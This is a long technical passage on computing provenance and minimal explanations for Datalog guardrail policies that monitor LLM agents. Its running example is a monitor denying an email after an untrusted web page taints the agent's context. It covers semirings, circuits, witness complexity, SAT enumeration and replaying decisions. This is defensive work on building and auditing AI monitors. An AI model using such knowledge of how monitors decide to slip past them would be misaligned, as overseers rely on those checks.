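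Tannen's access-control semiring is useful when parts of an explanation are confidential. Its values are clearance levels from public to top secret. A proof requires the strictest level among the facts it uses, and a result with several proofs requires only the most lenient of their levels. Suppose the label on r1 comes from a secret list of dangerous sites, the label on r3 is confidential, and everything else is public. The proof through r2 alone requires only confidential clearance, so the result is "confidential". An employee with that clearance could read a complete reason for the block without learning about the secret list.

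### From polynomials back to witnesses

Tannen arranges the main kinds of provenance in a hierarchy, with polynomials at the top because they contain the most information. Dropping coefficients, exponents or absorbed terms from the polynomial gives the others. Deny(a5) is too simple to show all the differences, so this example uses the rule that fires when an email's body and attachment are both tainted. If both came from m4, the polynomial contains the square of Tainted(m4). With every fact except the page labels set to 1, that square is (2·u1 + u2)².

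| What we keep | Tannen's name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | N[X] | 4·u1² + 4·u1·u2 + u2² |
| Exponents, but no coefficients | B[X] | u1² + u1·u2 + u2² |
| Coefficients, but no exponents | Trio(X) | 4·u1 + 4·u1·u2 + u2 |
| Neither, which gives why-provenance | Why(X) | u1 + u1·u2 + u2 |
| Exponents, with absorption | Sorp(X) | u1² + u1·u2 + u2² |
| No exponents, with absorption | PosBool(X) | u1 + u2 |
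| Only the facts that occur, which gives lineage | Which(X) | u1, u2 |

The term 4·u1·u2 stands for the four ambiguous proofs that trace the body to one page's label and the attachment to the other's. In the discussion of proof trees, these proofs added an unnecessary witness. Gatterbauer warns of the algebraic cause in his lecture. In why-provenance, using a single fact twice is the same as using it once, so we can drop the exponent of d1, but we can't do the same for a sum, because squaring u1 + u2 produces the extra term u1·u2.

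Absorption removes u1·u2 only after the exponents have been dropped. In Sorp(X), which keeps the exponents, u1·u2 stays because it is not a multiple of u1² or u2². The slides *PODS 2025 Datalog Circuit* (2025) give a similar pair of examples, in which absorption reduces pq + p²q³ to pq but leaves p²q + pq² unchanged. Costs and confidences depend on the exponents, so both can be calculated from Sorp(X), while PosBool(X) would wrongly give 6 as the lowest cost of a proof of Deny(a5).

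### Recursion and infinite sums

The polynomial for Deny(a5) is finite because the event graph has no loops. In the delegation example, agents A and B delegate to each other, so Trusted(A) has infinitely many proofs. Its annotation would be an infinite sum, but the rules still give one finite equation for each derived fact:

```
Trusted(A) = r + q·Trusted(B)
Trusted(B) = p·Trusted(A)
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Trusted(A) = r + p·q·Trusted(A). In ordinary algebra we could solve this by subtracting and dividing, but a semiring may allow neither. We can instead start with both values at 0 and apply the equations repeatedly. Trusted(A) becomes r, then r + r·p·q, then r + r·p·q + r·p²·q², and so on towards the infinite sum:

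```
Trusted(A) = r·(1 + p·q + p²·q² + p³·q³ + ...)
```

Each term records the number of times a proof goes round the loop. An expression like this is a formal power series, which assigns a coefficient to every product of facts and may have infinitely many terms. "Formal" means we treat it as a list of coefficients and don't ask whether the sum approaches a number.

The coefficients can grow. Green and colleagues consider a rule that joins any two paths into a longer one, applied to a single edge from a node to itself. If the edge is labeled w, the path from the node to itself is annotated w + w² + 2w³ + 5w⁴ + 14w⁵ and so on. The coefficient 5 is the number of ways to assemble a four-step path from shorter ones. The delegation rule adds only one step at a time, so its coefficients are all 1.

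A coefficient can also be infinite. Suppose one rule makes every owner an administrator and another makes every administrator an owner. A proof can go back and forth between the rules any number of times without using another base fact, so infinitely many proofs have exactly the same leaves. Green and colleagues proved that infinite coefficients arise only from cycles like this one, in which each rule's body is a single derived fact. They also give an algorithm that checks whether a result has a finite polynomial and, if so, computes it.

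Evaluating a power series requires a semiring in which growing sums have a limit. Truth values, costs and confidences already have this property, but the whole numbers need an extra value for infinity. With that value added, the number of proofs of Trusted(A) comes out as infinite, which is correct but of little use to an auditor.

Other questions have finite answers. If r, p and q each have weight 1, the proofs of Trusted(A) have total weights 1, 3, 5 and so on. The minimum is 1, because each trip round the loop adds weight. In the confidence semiring, each trip multiplies by values no greater than 1, so it cannot improve the best result either.

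Both semirings are absorptive, meaning that they obey the absorption law. In the series for Trusted(A), this law removes r·p·q and every later term, because each is a multiple of r. This leaves r, which is also the explanation an auditor needs.

The same thing happens for every Datalog program. *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (Fan, Koutris and Roy, 2025) gives a short proof. Cutting the loops out of a proof tree leaves a shorter tree whose product divides the original tree's product and absorbs it, so only the finitely many non-recursive trees contribute to the sum.

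Some other semirings also reach a fixed answer after enough rounds, but the law a + a = a, which removes duplicates, is not enough to guarantee this. Taking the minimum satisfies that law even when weights can be negative, but a loop with a negative total weight lowers the result every round, so the minimum never settles. A policy writer who wanted to use negative weights as "credit" for trusted delegations would have to avoid such loops.

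The absorptive polynomials of Sorp(X) need no limit on the number of rounds, because any set of products in which none divides another is finite, so Sorp(X) is a good general form for recursive policies. The basic theory assumes rules without "not", but *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) covers semirings for logics that combine negation with recursion.

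### Storing provenance as a circuit

Even a finite polynomial can be too long to write out. FORGE links each message to everything in the model's history. Suppose an agent reads one untrusted page and then writes 20 messages, each with the page and all earlier messages in its context. The taint can reach each message directly or through any selection of the earlier ones, so the number of routes doubles with every message. For the twentieth message, Tainted has 524,288 proofs, and the polynomial has a term for each.

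The calculation behind the polynomial is much shorter, because each message's annotation is a sum of products that uses the annotations of earlier messages, which we can refer to by name without expanding. For all 20 messages, this takes 400 additions and multiplications in total.

A provenance circuit stores the calculation in this form, as an acyclic graph whose inputs are base facts and whose other nodes, called gates, each add or multiply two earlier values. Any number of later gates can reuse a gate's result. The middle column of the earlier table for the blocked email is in effect a circuit, since it refers to facts such as Tainted(r1) instead of repeating their proofs. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, so a developer can change the labels and recompute the answer without expanding the polynomial.

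Recursive rules can create loops, but a circuit cannot contain one. Deutch, Milo and colleagues solved this problem for absorptive semirings in *Circuits for Datalog Provenance* (2014). As Fan and colleagues restate the result, any fixed Datalog program has a circuit whose size grows only polynomially with the number of base facts. The circuit has roughly one part for each way to fill in a rule's variables from the record. According to *A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation* (2021), unrolling the loops takes at most n + 1 layers for n derivable facts. The delegation example has two such facts, Trusted(A) and Trusted(B), so three layers are enough.

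The saving depends on reusing intermediate results. Fan and colleagues contrast circuits with formulas, in which the result of a gate can feed only one other gate. A formula corresponds to an explanation written as one self-contained expression, which must repeat the reason m4 is tainted wherever that reason matters. Non-recursive policies always have formulas of polynomial size, but the recursive taint rule does not. Fan and colleagues prove that rules of its class have such formulas only if the number of evaluation rounds has a fixed limit. The taint rule has no such limit because taint can travel along a chain of any length.

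An explanation of a long run should therefore name the intermediate steps. For example, "The email is tainted because m4 is tainted", with a separate entry for m4, can stay short even when a full list of routes would be long.

### Other ways to annotate recursive rules

Bourgaux and colleagues compared six definitions of provenance, not all of which add over all proof trees. Two are based on models, where a model is an assignment of values to facts that satisfies every rule. The table below shows the number of proofs of Deny(a5) under each definition when every base fact has the value 1.

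| Definition | Count for Deny(a5) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All proof trees | 3 | Needs a semiring with infinite sums |
| Non-recursive trees | 3 | Hard to compute in general |
| Minimal-depth trees | 2 | Misses longer alternatives; can mishandle joint use |
| Trees with minimal depth at every node | 2 | Misses longer alternatives |
| Annotated models | 2 | Does not add alternatives from different rules |
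| Set-annotated models | 1 | Merges alternatives with equal values; can mishandle joint use |

The all-trees definition is Green and colleagues' original one. It matches the simplest evaluation method, which applies every rule in every round. The definition that requires minimal depth at every node matches semi-naive evaluation, a common optimisation that derives each fact only once. Both minimal-depth definitions omit the route through both pages, so their polynomials have only two terms.

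The annotated-model definition corresponds to some ways of counting duplicates in data exchange and in databases with ontologies. It adds the values of alternative derivations within one rule, but takes the larger value when two rules derive the same fact. Page r2 is tainted by its own label under one rule and by its link to r1 under another, so this definition counts the two derivations as one. The set-annotated definition keeps a set of values for each fact. Every proof in the example has the value 1, so the set has one member.

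With either of these two definitions, we can't reliably compute once and evaluate later. If we start with labels, both give the full polynomial with three terms, which equals 3 when every label is set to 1. If we start with ones, they give 2 and 1 respectively. A system that stored polynomials could give a different count from one that counted directly, even if both used the same definition.

The all-trees definition lets one calculation be translated into other semirings by any homomorphism that preserves limits. The non-recursive definition allows any homomorphism and also works in semirings without infinite sums. But Bourgaux and colleagues show that no efficient method can produce a circuit for it in the power-series semiring unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Minimal-depth provenance has compact circuits in any semiring, which helps explain its appeal in practice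 even though it leaves out some proofs.

If the semiring is absorptive, all the definitions except the two based on minimal depth agree, so questions about truth, cost, confidence or clearance have the same answer whichever of those definitions an engine uses. An engine that keeps only minimal-depth proofs can still report too little confidence in the denial, for the same reason that it can give wrong answers about deletions.

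### When the extra detail is worth having

A user whose email was blocked needs only one witness, which identifies the untrusted page and the sensitive file. A polynomial would also give the exponent of d1, but that would not help the user decide what to do. Why-provenance is also enough to answer a developer's "what if" questions about removing facts.

How-provenance is useful when facts have weights that may change. Suppose a classifier assigned the labels u1 and u2, and a new version gives the two pages different scores. The developer can put the new scores into the stored polynomial and recompute the confidence in the verdict without running the policy again. But this works only for facts that were originally recorded. If the classifier's cut-off had excluded a third page, no term would include it, and a new score for that page could not affect the result. If scores may be revised, the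 system should therefore record doubtful facts with low values instead of discarding them.

A polynomial normally shows which facts a proof used but not which rules, so a developer with several overlapping policies could not tell which one blocked the email. The developer can label each Deny rule by adding a base fact to its body. Setting one rule's label to 0 then shows whether the remaining policies would still block the email.

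The polynomial still leaves out part of the proof. It includes d1 twice but doesn't show that one use carries the taint and the other carries the secret. To follow the reasoning, a reader needs the proof tree or a circuit whose gates are labeled with the derived facts.

The number of proofs is the figure most likely to mislead. Deny(a5) has three proofs, but two of them rely on the same label for page r1, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The number also depends on how the policy is written. In the earlier example of a rule with a redundant condition, the old version gives Exposed(m4) the polynomial d2·u1 + d3·u2. The new version multiplies this by d2 + d3 + d4, because the extra condition can match any of the three inputs. The number of proofs rises from two to six and the minimum cost from 2 to 3, although the two versions are equivalent.

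For most guardrails, then, a circuit for absorptive polynomials is the best form to store. It stays finite for recursive policies, supports the calculations for cost, confidence and clearance, and can supply the minimal witnesses to show to users. In the redundant-condition example, it also keeps the terms with d4 that would help a developer find the mistake. It doesn't preserve the number of proofs, but few readers should rely on that number.

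## Computing an explanation from a Datalog engine

A provenance circuit is compact, but people read witnesses or proof trees to find out why an email was blocked. The implementer therefore has to decide how many of these to compute and when. The blocked email has only three witnesses, but a slightly longer run can have more than a million.

### A million reasons from eighty edges

Suppose a run starts from an untrusted web page and continues in stages. In the first stage, two sub-agents read the page and reply, and the main agent summarizes both replies. In each later stage, two sub-agents read only the previous summary, and the main agent summarizes their replies. Each stage adds four dependency edges, two into the replies and two out of them. The taint can pass through either reply, so after k stages there are 4k edges and 2^k witnesses for the taint on the last summary. With 20 stages,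 there are 80 edges and 1,048,576 witnesses.

Each witness contains 40 edges and the page's label. No witness contains another, so keeping only the subset-minimal ones does not shorten the list. A faster algorithm would not help either, because the output is too long. A monitor can instead find one witness, check a proposed one, or produce a few at a time.

### How hard it is to recognise a witness

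Calautti and colleagues analysed the checking problem, which is deciding whether a given subset of the facts labels the leaves of some proof tree for a derived fact. They studied its data complexity, meaning how the computation needed depends on the number of facts when the rules are fixed. This suits a guardrail because a policy of a few dozen rules stays the same while the record grows with every message.

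For recursive rules, the problem is NP-complete, so a correct "yes" always has a short proof, but no known algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time in every case. It remains NP-complete even with linear recursion, in which a rule's body contains at most one derived fact. Without recursion, the problem is in AC0, a class of very easy problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. These results hold whether we accept all proof trees or only the non-recursive, minimal-depth or unambiguous ones.

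Running a fixed set of Datalog rules takes only polynomial time, so deciding whether the monitor must block an email can be easier than deciding whether a given set of facts is a witness for the block. We can test whether the set is sufficient by running the rules on it. But a witness must also have no facts left over, so we may have to find a proof that takes a detour through every fact in the set. Calautti and colleagues show that this search can encode 3SAT, a standard hard problem about Boolean formulas. For unambiguous trees, they encode the problem of finding a round trip that visits every node of a graph exactly once.

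They also had to show that a "yes" always has a short proof, which isn't obvious because proof trees can be arbitrarily large. If the same derived fact occurs on one branch more times than there are base facts, two of those occurrences must have the same set of leaves below them. We can then cut out the part between them without losing a leaf. Further steps limit the number of different subproofs for each fact and merge identical ones, which leaves a graph of polynomial size. Non-recursive rules are easier because their proof trees have a limited number of shapes, so one fixed query can check the candidate against all of them.

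The hardness result shows only that some recursive policies are hard, and its proof uses rules designed for the purpose. The five rules of the data-leak policy are not hard in this sense. A candidate is a witness for Deny(a5) if it consists of exactly x, one untrusted label, one sensitive label, and the edges of a path to a5 from each labelled event. The two paths may share edges, as they share d1. On an event graph without loops, a standard network-flow algorithm can check this in polynomial time.

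*Below and Above Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem also becomes tractable for every policy without "not" if we keep only the subset-minimal witnesses. To check a candidate, we run the rules on it and confirm that they yield the verdict, then rerun them with each fact left out in turn and confirm that they no longer do. A witness with six facts takes seven short runs. An auditor can therefore check a minimal witness without trusting the software that found it.

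The same paper considers the opposite change, recording how many times each fact occurs in a proof. This increases the complexity in only one case, where the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

### Two numbers for every derived fact

Finding a single proof takes little computation, and an engine can do most of it while evaluating the rules. Zhao, Subotić and Scholz (2020), in *Debugging Large-scale Datalog*, added this to Soufflé, the engine that FORGE uses, to help developers debug large rule sets, mostly ones for analysing software. Storing a complete proof tree for every fact would have exhausted the memory even on moderately sized inputs, so Soufflé stores two numbers per fact, one identifying the rule that derived the fact and the other giving the height of its lowest proof tree.

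A base fact has height 0. The height of a derived fact is one more than the greatest height among the facts in the rule's body. If the engine later finds a lower proof of the same fact, it replaces the numbers. With the five rules of the data-leak policy numbered from top to bottom, the example run gets these annotations:

| Derived fact | Rule | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted(r1) | 1 | 1 |
| Tainted(r2) | 1 | 1 |
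| HasSecret(r3) | 3 | 1 |
| Tainted(m4) | 2 | 2 |
| HasSecret(m4) | 4 | 2 |
| Tainted(a5) | 2 | 3 |
| HasSecret(a5) | 4 | 3 |
| Deny(a5) | 5 | 4 |

When someone asks about Deny(a5), Soufflé builds the proof from the top down:

1. The annotation of Deny(a5) names rule 5. The engine looks for facts that match the body of that rule and have heights below 4. It finds x, Tainted(a5) and HasSecret(a5).
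2. For Tainted(a5), it looks for a dependency edge from a tainted event, with heights below 3. It finds d1 and Tainted(m4).
3. For Tainted(m4), the heights must be below 2. Both pages qualify, and the engine takes the first match. If that is r1, the proof continues with d2 and Tainted(r1).
4. For Tainted(r1), it finds u1. The secret's side works the same way and ends at s.

The leaves x, s, d1, d4, d2 and u1 together form one of the three witnesses. The height falls at every step, so the search can't loop. In the delegation example, Trusted(A) has height 1 and comes from the rule about roots of trust, so its proof is r alone.

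Zhao and colleagues prove that the heights are minimal once evaluation finishes. In the worst case, the engine may have to lower the heights of many facts repeatedly, and the extra work can grow with the square of the number of derived facts. They found that this rarely happens in practice. They tested the method with Doop, a framework for analysing Java programs, on inputs that produce tens of millions of derived facts. On average, evaluation took 1.31 times as long and used 1.76 times as much memory as without the annotations.

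They chose height because developers explore a proof a few levels at a time, so a lower proof takes fewer steps to explore. Proofs in Doop can be more than 200 levels high. Guardrail proofs will often be much lower with FORGE, which links each message to the model's whole context. The lowest proof then takes the direct edge from the untrusted page to the latest message, even if the page's text got there through a series of summaries. This proof is correct, but it may leave out the steps a developer wants to see.

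The method also works for other measures, such as the number of nodes in the proof or the heights of the k lowest proofs, if they meet two conditions. The engine must be able to calculate the measure for a fact from the values for the rule's body, and the value must not fall as a proof grows. Counting nodes meets both conditions but, like the minimum cost, may not lead to the smallest witness.

### Asking a SAT solver for one witness after another

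Soufflé's annotations give a single proof of minimal height, so a developer who wants to see the longer route through both pages needs another method. Calautti, Livshits and colleagues translate the search into a Boolean formula in *Computing the Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries via SAT Solvers*. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that make such a formula true, and reports if there are none. SAT solvers are fast on many problems that are hard in theory.

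The method first works backwards from Deny(a5) to collect every rule application that could contribute to the verdict. The result, called the downward closure, contains 17 facts in the example, nine base and eight derived, connected by ten rule applications. Tainted(m4) and Tainted(r2) each have two applications that could derive them, and the other derived facts have one each.

The formula has a variable for each fact, for each rule application and for each link between a derived fact and a fact in the body of its rule. A true variable means that the item is part of the proof. Four groups of conditions ensure that the chosen items form a proper proof:

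- If a link is in the proof, so are the facts at both ends.
- The verdict is in the proof and nothing depends on it. Every other fact in the proof must support something, so the solver can't add unused facts.
- Each derived fact in the proof comes from one rule application, and its links lead to exactly the facts in that rule's body.
- The links contain no loop.

Each fact has only one variable, so it can have only one derivation in the proof, however many times the proof uses it. This is exactly what makes a proof tree unambiguous, and the restriction keeps the formula small. Calautti and colleagues say it is unclear how to make the approach practical for ambiguous trees.

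When the solver finds a solution, the base facts whose variables are true form a witness. The program then adds a condition that rules out this exact set and runs the solver again. If the first witness is the one with d2 and u1, the new condition requires at least one of that witness's six facts to be absent or at least one of d3, d5 and u2 to be present. For Deny(a5), three runs give the three witnesses, and a fourth shows that no more exist. In the run with 20 stages, a user could stop after the first five of the million witnesses.

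The added condition excludes only one set, so a later answer may contain an earlier one plus some unnecessary facts. The redundant condition in the Exposed rule would cause this. A monitor should therefore reduce each answer to a subset-minimal set before showing it to users.

Calautti and colleagues tested the method on a laptop with five groups of benchmarks. For each query and database, they chose 100 results at random to explain.

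| Benchmark | What the rules compute | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| TClosure | which nodes of a Bitcoin or Facebook network are connected | 88,200 and 235,000 |
| Doctors | seven queries from a data-exchange benchmark | 100,000 |
| Galen | relations between concepts in a medical ontology | 26,500 to 82,000 |
| Andersen | which objects a program's pointers may refer to | 68,000 to 6.8 million |
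| CSDA | possible null references in large programs such as Linux | 10 million to 44 million |

Preparing the formula took a few seconds in most cases, and between half a minute and a minute for the two largest Andersen databases. Almost all of that time was spent computing the downward closure. After that, most witnesses took less than a millisecond each to find. For each result, the program stopped after 10,000 witnesses or five minutes.

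They also compared their SAT-based program with an earlier one by Elhalawati, Krötzsch and Mennicke, which computes all witnesses at once. Their program was consistently faster. On the largest Galen database, 41 of the earlier program's 100 runs reached the five-minute limit. The two programs don't compute quite the same thing, because the earlier one includes witnesses from ambiguous trees.

None of these benchmarks is a guardrail policy, but they give a rough idea of the scale. A run of 300 events, with an edge to each event from every earlier one, would have 44,850 edges, which is within the range of the Galen databases. A delay of seconds would be too long before every tool call but acceptable for a developer investigating a denial.

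### Including the rules in the explanation

A witness lists facts but not rules. In *Rule-aware Datalog Fact Explanation Using Group-SAT Solver*, Charoensit, Carral and colleagues look for explanations that contain both. In their example, the only fact is that Alice is her own boss. One rule makes every boss a manager. A second makes anyone who is their own boss a CEO, and a third makes every CEO a manager. "Alice is a manager" therefore has one witness but two explanations, the fact with the first rule and the fact with the other two.

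The method writes the facts and all the rule applications as a formula, then adds the claim that the verdict is false. This makes the formula contradictory, because the facts and rules imply the verdict. A minimal unsatisfiable set is a part of the formula that is still contradictory but would stop being so if we removed anything from it. Removing the claim that the verdict is false from this set leaves a minimal argument for the verdict, meaning that every part of it is needed.

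This simple version can mislead when two rules lead to the same step. Suppose a company's security team and privacy team each write a rule that denies any tainted external send. When applied to a5, both rules become the same statement, "if x and Tainted(a5), then Deny(a5)". The formula contains this statement once, so the solver finds one argument where there should be two. The program then translates the statement back into rules and lists both teams' rules as part of the explanation. A developer could easily conclude that deleting either rule would unblock the email, but the other rule would still block it.

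Charoensit and colleagues solve this by putting all the applications of a rule into a group named after the rule. The solver can only keep or drop whole groups, so dropping a group corresponds to deleting its rule from the policy. Identical statements from different rules now stay separate, and each team's rule gets its own explanation. In the original data-leak policy, Deny(a5) has three explanations, each consisting of one of the three witnesses and all five rules.

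As with the SAT method, it helps to discard irrelevant facts before calling the solver. Ideally, the program would keep only the facts that occur in some minimal explanation, but Charoensit and colleagues show that identifying them is NP-complete. (They state this for a fixed set of rules, but the rules in their proof change with the formula they encode.) Their program therefore keeps everything it can reach by tracing rule applications back from the verdict. This may include unnecessary facts, but they don't change the explanations.

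They tested the program on 24 ontologies translated into Datalog, with five results to explain in each. They picked the results that took the most rounds to derive, since these should be the hardest. Recording all the rule applications took tenths of a second and is needed only once per ontology. Tracing back from a result took tens of milliseconds, and the solver took only a few more. But an agent's record changes with every event, so a monitor would have to extend the stored rule applications during the run or rebuild them after a denial.

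### Keeping only the best few proofs

Another option is to rank the proofs by weight and keep the best k. Deutch, Gilad and Moskovitch developed a system that does this for the kind of proof the user describes. Zhao and colleagues point out that such selective systems must be given the question before they evaluate the rules, so every new question requires another evaluation.

Scallop, a language that combines Datalog-style rules with neural networks, can keep the k most probable proofs of each derived fact as it evaluates the rules. With the label confidences used earlier, k = 1 would keep only the proof through r2 and give the denial a probability of 0.72. Setting k = 2 would also keep one of the proofs from r1 and give the exact probability, 0.768. In the run with 20 stages, each event would have at most k proofs instead of up to a million. However, a proof that shares facts with another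 part of the final proof could rank higher later, and the engine may already have dropped it.

### Rules that contain "not"

The complexity results and solver methods above cover rules without negation. Many guardrail policies need negation, for example to deny a payment that nobody has approved. Soufflé allows negated conditions in rules, but its proof trees show them as true without giving a reason. Bogaerts, Calautti and colleagues set out to define witnesses for these rules in *Why(-Not)-Provenance for Datalog with Negation*. This was difficult because the usual definitions of Datalog with negation do not use proof trees, so there were no leaves to collect.

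A justification graph replaces the proof tree, and its nodes can be present or absent facts. A present fact still needs one rule application that derives it. For an absent fact, the graph must show that every possible rule application fails, so it includes one failed condition from each. The leaves are base facts that are in the record or missing from it.

Unlike a proof tree, a justification graph may contain a loop. Bogaerts and colleagues give the example of a five-node network with a path from node a to node e but none back. There is no path from e to a partly because there is none from d to a, and there is none from d to a partly because there is none from e to a. This circular reasoning is harmless as long as no edge leads from d or e to the other three nodes, so the explanation consists of the six missing edges that could have done so. Facts that are present, however, can't support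 themselves in this way.

The definition covers two standard ways to interpret negation. Under the well-founded semantics, a fact can be true, false or unknown. Under the stable model semantics, the rules can have several acceptable outcomes or none. The two agree on policies in which no predicate depends on its own negation, and Soufflé's standard evaluation accepts only such policies. Bogaerts and colleagues prove that recognising a witness is NP-complete under both semantics, whether the fact is present or absent. Adding negation to recursive rules therefore does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

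### Recording during every check or only after a denial

A monitor can record provenance each time it checks an action, or run an ordinary check and compute the provenance afterward if it denies the action. Zhao and colleagues had good reason to record everything in advance, since a precise Doop analysis can take days and a developer may ask many questions about one result. After one annotated evaluation, Soufflé can answer all of them without running the rules again.

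A guardrail, by contrast, has to keep each check short because the agent is waiting, and most allowed actions will never need an explanation. Soufflé's average overhead allows a rough comparison. If an ordinary check takes one unit of time, annotating every check adds 0.31 units to each, while repeating a check with annotations adds 1.31 units, but only for denied actions. Recomputing therefore takes less time overall as long as the monitor denies fewer than about 24 per cent of the actions it checks (0.31 divided by 1.31). It also avoids the extra memory use during normal operation.

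The figure assumes that every check is a complete evaluation. A monitor may instead keep the facts derived in earlier checks and add only what is new. Its ordinary checks then take much less computation than a complete evaluation, but recomputing after a denial means evaluating the whole run again. Annotations may then be worthwhile even if denials are rare, particularly in long runs.

For most guardrails, recomputing after a denial seems to be the better default. One annotated evaluation can give the agent a first witness, and the SAT and unsatisfiable-set methods can be run later, when a developer asks for alternatives. But the developer may not ask until days later, when the live system has changed.

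### What a later replay needs

A replay runs the rules again on the saved record. It does not call the language model or any tools, so it takes little compute and cannot have side effects. To be faithful, it must give the rules the same input they received at the time of the denial. This requires four things, each of which can change before the replay.

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
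|---|---|
| The base facts at the time of the decision | Someone labels r2 as untrusted after the block, and the replay cites that label as a reason |
| The policy version | A developer inserts a rule at the top of the file, and "rule 5" now means a different rule |
| The identity facts | Agent B has since lost the authority that agent A delegated to it |
| The outputs of external functions and classifiers | A new classifier gives r1 a lower score, and the fact u1 disappears |

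If the monitor only ever appends to the record, it can save the position at which each decision took place instead of copying the whole record each time. This works only if label changes are also appended and do not overwrite old entries. Stopping the replay at the saved position matters most for policies with "not", where a later fact can cancel a denial. For example, if a rule denies a payment because approval is missing and the approval arrives a minute later, a replay that includes the approval would allow the payment.

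Identity facts are easy to overlook because they usually come from a separate system, such as a company directory, that stores only the current state. The monitor should save the user, roles and delegations it passed to the rules. If it saves only the user's name, a later lookup may return different roles.

The same applies to anything the rules obtain from outside the record, such as a website's reputation or a classifier's judgement of a message. Running the classifier again may give a different answer even if nobody has updated it, because some models' output varies between runs. The monitor should save the answer, and preferably also the score, the cut-off and the classifier's version. A developer can then see whether u1 came from a score of 0.95 or 0.51.

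A faithful replay will reproduce the verdict, but not necessarily the explanation. Both pages in the example give a proof of height 4, and Soufflé returns whichever match it finds first. A different version of the engine could search in a different order and name r2 instead of r1. Both explanations would be correct, but a user who had already removed the first page from the task would be confused. The monitor should therefore save its original explanation along with the verdict. If a replay produces a different verdict, some part of the input is missing or has changed, and the developer should find the difference before relying on the new proof tree.

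## The fewest messages and tool calls, and the ones that made the difference

An engine returns a witness as a set of facts, but someone who asks why the monitor blocked an email will want to see messages and tool calls, which are usually fewer. For example, each of the two shorter witnesses for Deny(a5) has six facts, which concern only four events.

### From facts to events

Palumbo and colleagues sort FORGE's base facts into three classes. Event facts describe a single event, as x and u1 do. Provenance facts are the dependency edges, each of which mentions two events. Domain facts describe the surrounding system, such as a user's role or a file's classification, and need not mention any event.

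We can turn a witness into a list of events by collecting every event that its facts mention.

| Witness | Events |
|---|---|
| {x, s, d1, d4, d2, u1} | {a5, m4, r3, r1} |
| {x, s, d1, d4, d3, u2} | {a5, m4, r3, r2} |
| {x, s, d1, d4, d3, d5, u1} | {a5, m4, r3, r1, r2} |

All three witnesses are subset-minimal as sets of facts. When we treat them as sets of events, the third contains both of the others, so it is no longer minimal and only two explanations remain.

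The third witness becomes redundant because including an event also includes all its facts. A set of events is sufficient if the rules derive the verdict from all the recorded facts that mention no event outside the set. Including r1, r2 and m4 therefore also includes the edge d2 and the label u2, although the third witness uses neither.

A program that shortens explanations can easily conclude, wrongly, that both pages are necessary if it tests r2 against only the seven facts of the third witness. Removing r2 also removes d3 and d5, which leaves nothing among those facts to connect r1 to m4. The program has to test against the full record, in which d2 connects r1 to m4 directly.

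Some facts depend on an event but don't identify it. For example, FORGE's airline policy has a condition called UserErrorCancellationReason, which takes no arguments and depends on the reason the user gave for cancelling. If the rules derive this condition from a recorded message, the proof tree leads back to that message. But if other software determines the condition and supplies it as a base fact, the monitor has to save which message it came from. Otherwise the explanation will omit the one message that the user could correct.

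### Deciding what to take for granted

An explanation can leave out facts that the reader already knows or has no reason to doubt. We treat these as background, always keeping them in the record, and look for minimal sets of the other facts that complete a derivation. For rules without "not", *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) proves that the verdict still holds after facts are removed exactly when the remaining non-background facts contain one of these minimal sets.

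| Background | Minimal sets of other facts | Events they mention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the three witnesses | {a5, m4, r3, r1} and {a5, m4, r3, r2}, after minimising again |
| The five edges | {x, s, u1} and {x, s, u2} | {a5, r3, r1} and {a5, r3, r2} |
| The five edges and x | {s, u1} and {s, u2} | {r3, r1} and {r3, r2} |

Message m4 disappears in the second row because it has no label of its own. This suits a user, who can recognise a web page or a file but may never have seen an intermediate message. A developer looking for a wrong edge should treat fewer facts as background, since background facts never appear in the explanation.

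Removing background facts from every witness can leave some witnesses no longer minimal. Suppose u2 comes from an undisputed list of malicious sites, and we make it the only background fact. The second witness shrinks to {x, s, d1, d4, d3}. The third contains all five of those facts plus d5 and u1, so it is no longer minimal and we have to discard it.

The background can also contain too much. If it includes the edges, x, s and u1, it yields the verdict by itself, so the only minimal set is empty and the explanation is blank. Changing u2, the one remaining fact, could not then lift the denial.

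### Removing events one at a time

We can find a minimal set of events without listing the witnesses. For rules without "not", it is enough to run the rules repeatedly on smaller and smaller parts of the record:

1. Start with every event. Keep the blocked action, a5, throughout, since the question is about it.
2. Take out one other event, along with every fact that mentions it, and run the rules.
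3. If the verdict still follows, leave the event out. If it doesn't, put the event and its facts back.
4. Continue until every event has had one test.

The result depends on the order of the tests:

| Test | Starting with r1 | Starting with r2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without r1: still denied, leave it out | Without r2: still denied, leave it out |
| 2 | Without r2: no denial, put it back | Without r1: no denial, put it back |
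| 3 | Without r3: no denial, put it back | Without r3: no denial, put it back |
| 4 | Without m4: no denial, put it back | Without m4: no denial, put it back |
| Result | {a5, m4, r3, r2} | {a5, m4, r3, r1} |

Of the two pages, the explanation names the one that the program tested later. Both results are correct.

One test per event is enough because these rules never derive more from fewer facts. If the verdict can't be derived without r3 while other events are present, it still can't be derived without r3 after some of those events are removed. This no longer holds if the rules use "not", because removing an event such as an approval can bring a denial back. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) uses the same procedure to find a minimal witness that two tables with duplicate rows are consistent. It deletes the edges of a flow network one by one, with at most one test per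 edge.

A run of 300 events needs 299 evaluations. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of less than a millisecond per check in customer-service tests of FORGE, and at that rate all 299 would take less than a third of a second. However, evaluating a cut-down record from scratch may take longer than a live check, because the live monitor receives most of its facts in advance.

Starting from a witness is usually quicker. If the engine has already returned the witness with d2 and u1, we restrict the record to its four events and test each one except a5. The number of evaluations then depends on the length of one proof, not the length of the run.

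### Searching in larger steps

QuickXplain, an algorithm from constraint solving, can discard many events with one evaluation. It splits the candidates in half and tests whether the first half is enough. If so, it discards the second half. If not, it searches the second half for the events that must be added to the first, and then searches the first half for the events needed alongside those.

If k of n candidates are necessary, QuickXplain needs at most about 2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k evaluations. For 4 necessary events out of 300, that is about 58. But if half of the 300 were necessary, the bound would be 600, twice as many as testing them one at a time would take. QuickXplain also takes an order of preference as input, so the developer still has to decide which page it should report.

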